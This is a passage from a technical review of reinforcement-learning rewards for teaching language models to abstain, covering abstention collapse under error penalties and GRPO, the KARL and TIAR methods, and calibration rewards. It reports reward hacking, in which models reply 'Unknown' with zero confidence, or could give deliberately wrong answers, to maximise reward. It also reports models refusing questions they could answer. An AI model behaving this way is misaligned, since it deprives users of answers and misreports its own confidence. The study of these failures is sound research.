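Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks create the same incentive, since they score an abstention no better than a mistake. Training or selecting models on such scores will favour guessing, even if a model has a good internal signal of when it is likely to be wrong. They propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). This penalty sets the threshold of Chow's rule to t.

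The argument about incentives is sound about what a model should do under the rule, but a model may not do it. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' own case study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

A model that has stopped abstaining may also be unable to start again, since reinforcement learning can't reward abstentions the model never produces. In one run, Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers in the first stage of training, then also rewarded abstentions on questions the model got wrong in the second. The final model still never abstained, and 44.5% of its answers were wrong. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by training on "I don't know" targets before reinforcement learning.

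### How a penalty for errors can lead to constant abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can go wrong in the other direction. One of their simulations has equal numbers of easy questions, on which the model's accuracy is 0.9, and hard ones, on which it is 0.2. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, so the accuracy threshold for answering is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. The best policy is therefore to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones.

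Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4 points. If each question had its own log-odds of answering, training would raise them on the easy questions and lower them on the hard ones. But in a language model, the questions share parameters. Suppose part of the log-odds is a single number common to all questions. Training on the hard questions lowers this number more than seven times as much as training on the easy ones raises it, so at first the model abstains more on both.

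The model could still recover by learning to tell the two kinds apart, but the updates that would teach it this become weaker as it abstains more. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds is

a(1 − a) × (average score for answering).

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.0099 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. It appears because a change in the log-odds of answering hardly changes the probability of answering when that probability is already close to 0 or 1.

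The main finding of Che and colleagues is that the penalty for leaving the starting model has a slope of a(1 − a) × β × (change in log-odds). The reward signal contains the same factor, a(1 − a), so the pull towards the starting model fades together with the reward signal. The penalty also has a finite maximum. If a model starts by answering every question with probability 0.88, complete abstention has a KL divergence of −ln 0.12, or about 2.1, from the starting model. At a β of 0.01 this subtracts 0.02 points, while abstaining on everything avoids an average loss of about 1.3 points per question. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence would prevent complete abstention, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero, but developers don't normally use that version.

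The collapse slows as the answering probability a shrinks. When a is small and the model treats all questions alike, the log-odds of answering fall at a rate of about D × a, where D is the average loss from answering everything. The probability a falls at a rate of about D × a², so 1/a grows steadily by D per unit of training time. Halving the answering rate from 5% to 2.5% therefore takes twice as much training as halving it from 10% to 5%. Che and colleagues prove a similar law for a model that can partly tell questions apart. Its average reward approaches zero roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

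The failure is easy to miss because the average reward starts below zero and rises towards zero throughout training, so the curve looks like steady improvement even as the model stops answering anything.

### When every reply in a group earns the same

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every reply in a group is an abstention, every reward is zero, so every difference is also zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When a model answers 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups of eight (0.99⁸). These identical rewards remove most of the training signal that could reverse a collapse into always abstaining, though they don't start the collapse.

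When exactly one reply in the group is an answer, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty for errors. A right answer gets an adjusted score of +√7, or 2.65, and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the developer set the penalty at 1 point or at 9. For a model that rarely answers, the threshold is therefore 0.5 whatever the intended penalty.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it answers a question, and a wrong answer loses 4.5 points. The model should abstain, and the updates push it towards abstaining while it answers often, but they push it back towards answering once answers become rare. Che and colleagues show that it settles at an answering rate on the order of one per group of replies sampled in training. The proportions of answers and abstentions in this stable mix mostly reflect the group size, though someone who sampled the model's replies might mistake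 the mix for calibrated doubt.

Some systems discard groups in which every reply gets the same reward and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the reward's expected effect per sampled reply. Each update is larger, but the model has to generate proportionally more replies for it.

### Collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the account on Qwen2.5 1.5B with trivia questions. The first token of each reply had to be either an "answer" marker or a "refuse" marker, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They chose a mix of high-accuracy and low-accuracy questions on which answering everything would lose points.

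On 500 new questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates in all three training runs. By update 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering even though it still could. In a control, they removed the reward signal from only the low-accuracy questions. The median probability stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on those questions had evidently caused the model to abstain on questions it could answer.

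One run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates but later recovered. The median stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates, then climbed back to 1.0 between updates 6,300 and 7,900. The theory allows for recovery once the model has learned to separate the questions sharply enough, though it predicts that this takes a very long time. Few developers would continue a run that had produced only refusals for thousands of updates.

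These experiments use one model family and data chosen to cause collapse. They also don't test ordinary refusals, which have no fixed first token.

### Why the same reward sometimes works

TruthRL, a method Wei and colleagues published in 2025, uses GRPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. They reported fewer wrong answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues see no contradiction. With a penalty of 1 point, the threshold is already 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation can't move it. Collapse also requires that answering every question would lose points, which may not be true of TruthRL's training data.

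Gao and colleagues ran TruthRL's reward on data that do meet this condition. Before training, both of their models gave more wrong answers than right ones on Natural Questions. At a batch size of 64, training quickly led to 100% abstention. With larger batches, accuracy also dropped early, but less severely. The collapse law describes the average update, so it doesn't predict any effect of batch size. Noise in the updates may therefore matter too.

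Gao and colleagues explain the collapse by counting the kinds of group that contain both abstentions and answers. Early in training, every answer in most of these groups is wrong, so abstaining looks better in nearly all of them. Che and colleagues describe the same imbalance between hard and easy questions.

The table shows their main results on Natural Questions, as percentages of all questions. "Labels from mistakes" again means that the training target was "I don't know" for questions the model got wrong.

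| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Labels from mistakes | 24.8 | 18.4 | 56.8 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 87.4 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

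For Llama, training with rewards worked better than training on targets. The model trained with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 abstained about as often as the one trained on labels from mistakes, but 75% of its answers were right, compared with 57%. For Qwen, the two methods gave similar results, and both Qwen models abstained on more than four in five questions.

KARL, Gao and colleagues' own method, bases its reward on whether any reply in the sampled group is right. If at least one is right, a right answer earns 1 point, and wrong answers and abstentions each lose 1. If none is right, an abstention earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1. In the first stage of training, this reward applies to half the questions, and the other half use a reward for right answers only. In the second stage, the KARL reward applies to all questions.

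This reward sets a threshold below 0.5. If the model samples eight replies and nearly all are answers, an abstention earns a point only when the other seven answers are all wrong. Answering therefore earns more on average when p, the probability that an answer is right, exceeds (1 − p)⁷, which happens above about p = 0.2. KARL should therefore encourage many answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. For Qwen, KARL gave 14.4 more right answers per 100 questions than the +1, 0 and −1 reward did, but also 19.1 more wrong ones. If right answers score +1 and wrong ones −1, KARL's Qwen model scores 2.1 per 100 questions and the simpler reward's model scores 6.8. For Llama, KARL is ahead by 26.0 to 23.4. The reliability score that Gao and colleagues report puts KARL ahead for both models because it gives more credit for answering.

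KARL's reward can also reinforce abstention. If a model rarely answers a question, a group of its responses will rarely contain a right answer, so abstentions will earn points even if the model knows the answer. With groups of eight, a model that is right half the time when it answers earns more by abstaining whenever it answers less than about 19% of the time. That may be why the first stage matters. Without the questions on which only right answers are rewarded, Llama's share of right answers was 36.0% instead of 42.7%.

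In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to adapt the +1, 0 and −1 reward to each question's difficulty. They estimate p̂, the share of attempted answers in the group that are right, and propose a reward of 1 − 2p̂ for abstaining instead of 0. The expected reward for answering is 2p̂ − 1, so abstaining is better when p̂ is below 0.5. That threshold is the same as under the original reward, though the change doubles the difference in expected reward between abstaining and answering.

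When Pan and colleagues put this reward directly into GRPO, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points, because a higher reward for abstaining raises the group's average and so weakens the signal for right answers. TIAR avoids this by adding 1 − 2p̂ to the abstentions' scores after GRPO has normalized them. It had a higher abstention score than the ordinary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, with almost the same accuracy. This is little evidence of an improvement, because coin flips would give at least 17 wins out of 31 about 36% of the time, and they trained each model only once. Neither version collapsed in 20 updates on 656 questions, which supports the view that the +1, 0 and −1 reward is safe in some settings. TIAR cannot correct a group in which every reply is an abstention, because p̂ is then undefined.

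### Rewarding stated confidence instead

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, which software compares with a threshold only after training, when people use the model. The reward for the report, based on the Brier score, is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when c equals p, the chance that the answer is right. Its slope with respect to c is 2(p − c), which doesn't fade as c approaches 0 or 1, so training always pushes c back toward p.

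A reward for calibration alone can encourage a model to give wrong answers deliberately. If the model is right 30% of the time and reports this honestly, it earns 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence, it earns 1. Removing this incentive requires a separate reward for correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), adds one point for a right answer. An honest model with accuracy p then earns p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p² on average, so it always earns more by becoming more accurate. Che and colleagues recommend adding more than one point, because with exactly one the incentive to improve vanishes when p is zero.

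The same Qwen models were trained this way with two points for a right answer. In the three runs with the smaller model, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model, trained once, ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The confidence came from a small component that reads the model's internal state, so these results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

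Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen 3 4B to state its confidence in words while solving hard mathematics problems from the DeepMath dataset. How often the model abstained depended heavily on the correctness reward. With a logarithmic reward for calibration and nothing for correctness, it abstained on 99.9% of test problems. With the Brier reward, it abstained on 98.8%. In both cases, the model could earn the maximum reward by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, and it learned to do so although the developers had never rewarded abstention as such. When they added one point for correctness to the logarithmic reward, the model abstained on only 0.55% of problems.

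Adding a correctness reward isn't always enough if the calibration reward is too strong. Suppose a correct answer gets one point and the Brier reward has double strength. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, its average reward is p − 2p(1 − p). This is negative when p is below 0.5, so a wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher reward. With the logarithmic reward, the same happens below about 0.65. Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen 2.5 3B. The table gives the model's accuracy on all test questions.

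| Data | Correctness only | Plus Brier | Plus double Brier | Plus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 63.4% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| HotpotQA with sources removed | 42.0% | 41.7% | 28.6% | 9.5% |
| DeepMath | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Damani and colleagues' single-strength Brier reward reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, on each of the four. The other two were very damaging where the model was usually wrong but nearly harmless where it was usually right. Che and colleagues' condition would predict this pattern, because giving up works as an abstention and the hard questions outweigh the easy ones.

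The larger Qwen 3 4B did not fully collapse in the same situation. On HotpotQA with sources removed, the logarithmic reward with a correctness point led it to abstain on 7% of easy questions, 45% of medium ones and 66% of hard ones. Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the model gives up answers it could have got right. Its accuracy on the hard questions fell from 21.3% to 10.5%. But these abstention rates are also roughly what a rule with a threshold of 0.65 should produce, so the accidental incentive led the model to abstain fairly selectively.

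Tan and colleagues prove that penalizing errors at a stated threshold and rewarding stated confidence belong to one family of rewards. A short calculation shows the link. Under the score that Terven and colleagues use, a right answer earns 1 − τ at a threshold of τ and a wrong one earns −τ. Suppose the software releases an answer at every threshold below the stated confidence c. A right answer then earns c − c²/2 on average, with all thresholds from 0 to 1 weighted equally, and a wrong one earns −c²/2. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is Damani and colleagues' reward apart from a constant. Training on that reward in effect trains the model for every threshold at once, and the model doesn't have to decide separately whether to answer.

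### Does trained abstention beat a confidence threshold?

Even without collapse, training a model to abstain is worthwhile only if it works better than a simple filter on the model's existing confidence. Terven and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-14B. They trained four versions with reinforcement learning, each with three random seeds, using 504 TriviaQA questions and thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the prompts.

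Version A compared replies in groups of four and trained on each question at one threshold. Version B used groups of eight. Version C kept groups of eight but trained on each question at all three thresholds. Version D matched C, except that its reward always used a threshold of 0.75, whatever threshold the prompt stated. The filter releases an answer only if the original model's adjusted judgement of it exceeds the threshold. The selector is the separately trained copy of the model that rates answers.

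The table gives averages over two thresholds that weren't in training, 0.65 and 0.85. Always abstaining scores zero.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Wrong, of answers given | NQ-Open: score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% |
| Version A | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 | 12.8% |
| Version B | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 | 12.5% |
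| Version C | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% |
| Version D | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% |
| Confidence filter | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% |
| Trained selector | +0.043 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved on the original model's decisions, but on TriviaQA all four versions scored below the filter on average. Each of the three changes between versions raised the average score, but results varied so much between seeds that none of the gains was statistically reliable. The twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for the three selectors.

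On NQ-Open, version C scored slightly better than the filter, but every method scored below zero. At a threshold of 0.85, the filter released one wrong answer out of 500 and no correct ones.

None of these versions collapsed, although the original model's answers were right too rarely to earn points at the thresholds used. The runs were short, at 252 updates each. There was a milder failure: the stated threshold had little effect. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points in version C and 2.2 in version D, whose reward ignored the stated threshold. Terven and colleagues point to one possible reason. If all the replies in a group are answers, a higher threshold subtracts the same amount from every reward, and comparing replies within the group cancels it out. The model can learn about the threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

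Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with supervised targets instead of rewards, in a design very close to conflicting targets with a cue. Each of 2,276 TriviaQA questions appeared in the training set with different thresholds in the prompt. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the target was an answer only if the model's adjusted confidence was above the threshold. With no threshold, the target was always an answer, so the same question could have an answer as its target in one prompt and an abstention in another.

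The trained model didn't learn a general rule. It answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 0.5, which was in the training data, but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which wasn't. At 0.75 it answered 1%, and at 0.9 it answered none. Only 3.3% of the training questions had an answer as their target at 0.9, so training taught the model to abstain almost always at that threshold, and it apparently extended this to 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt, an instruction unrelated to confidence, raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%.

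Training at four thresholds instead of two partly fixed this. Coverage fell steadily from 64% at a threshold of 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But at 0.75 the model still did no better than always abstaining, and the added sentence about short replies had the same effect as before. A threshold applied outside the original model did better at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, but slightly worse than always abstaining at 0.9.

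Training the stated confidence didn't reliably avoid collapse either. Moon fine-tuned three copies of OLMo 3 to state their adjusted confidence as a percentage. Two of them stated 29% for about 99% of their answers, so a threshold could separate almost none of them. Moon used supervised targets, not the rewards that Damani and colleagues recommend. With Qwen2.5 7B, the same method produced 14 different values and a useful ranking, and training the decision to abstain also worked well at 0.75, a threshold not used in training. Moon ran each of these only once.

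Moon also cites a 2025 experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for a single penalty beat an outside threshold when that penalty was high. A developer who needs only one fixed threshold may therefore do well to train for it. An outside filter has a practical advantage when users can change the threshold, because raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers. But the filter still needs enough labelled questions. In Moon's test on OLMo 3, a filter at 0.75 adjusted with 100 labelled questions scored worse than always abstaining, while one adjusted with 200 scored better.
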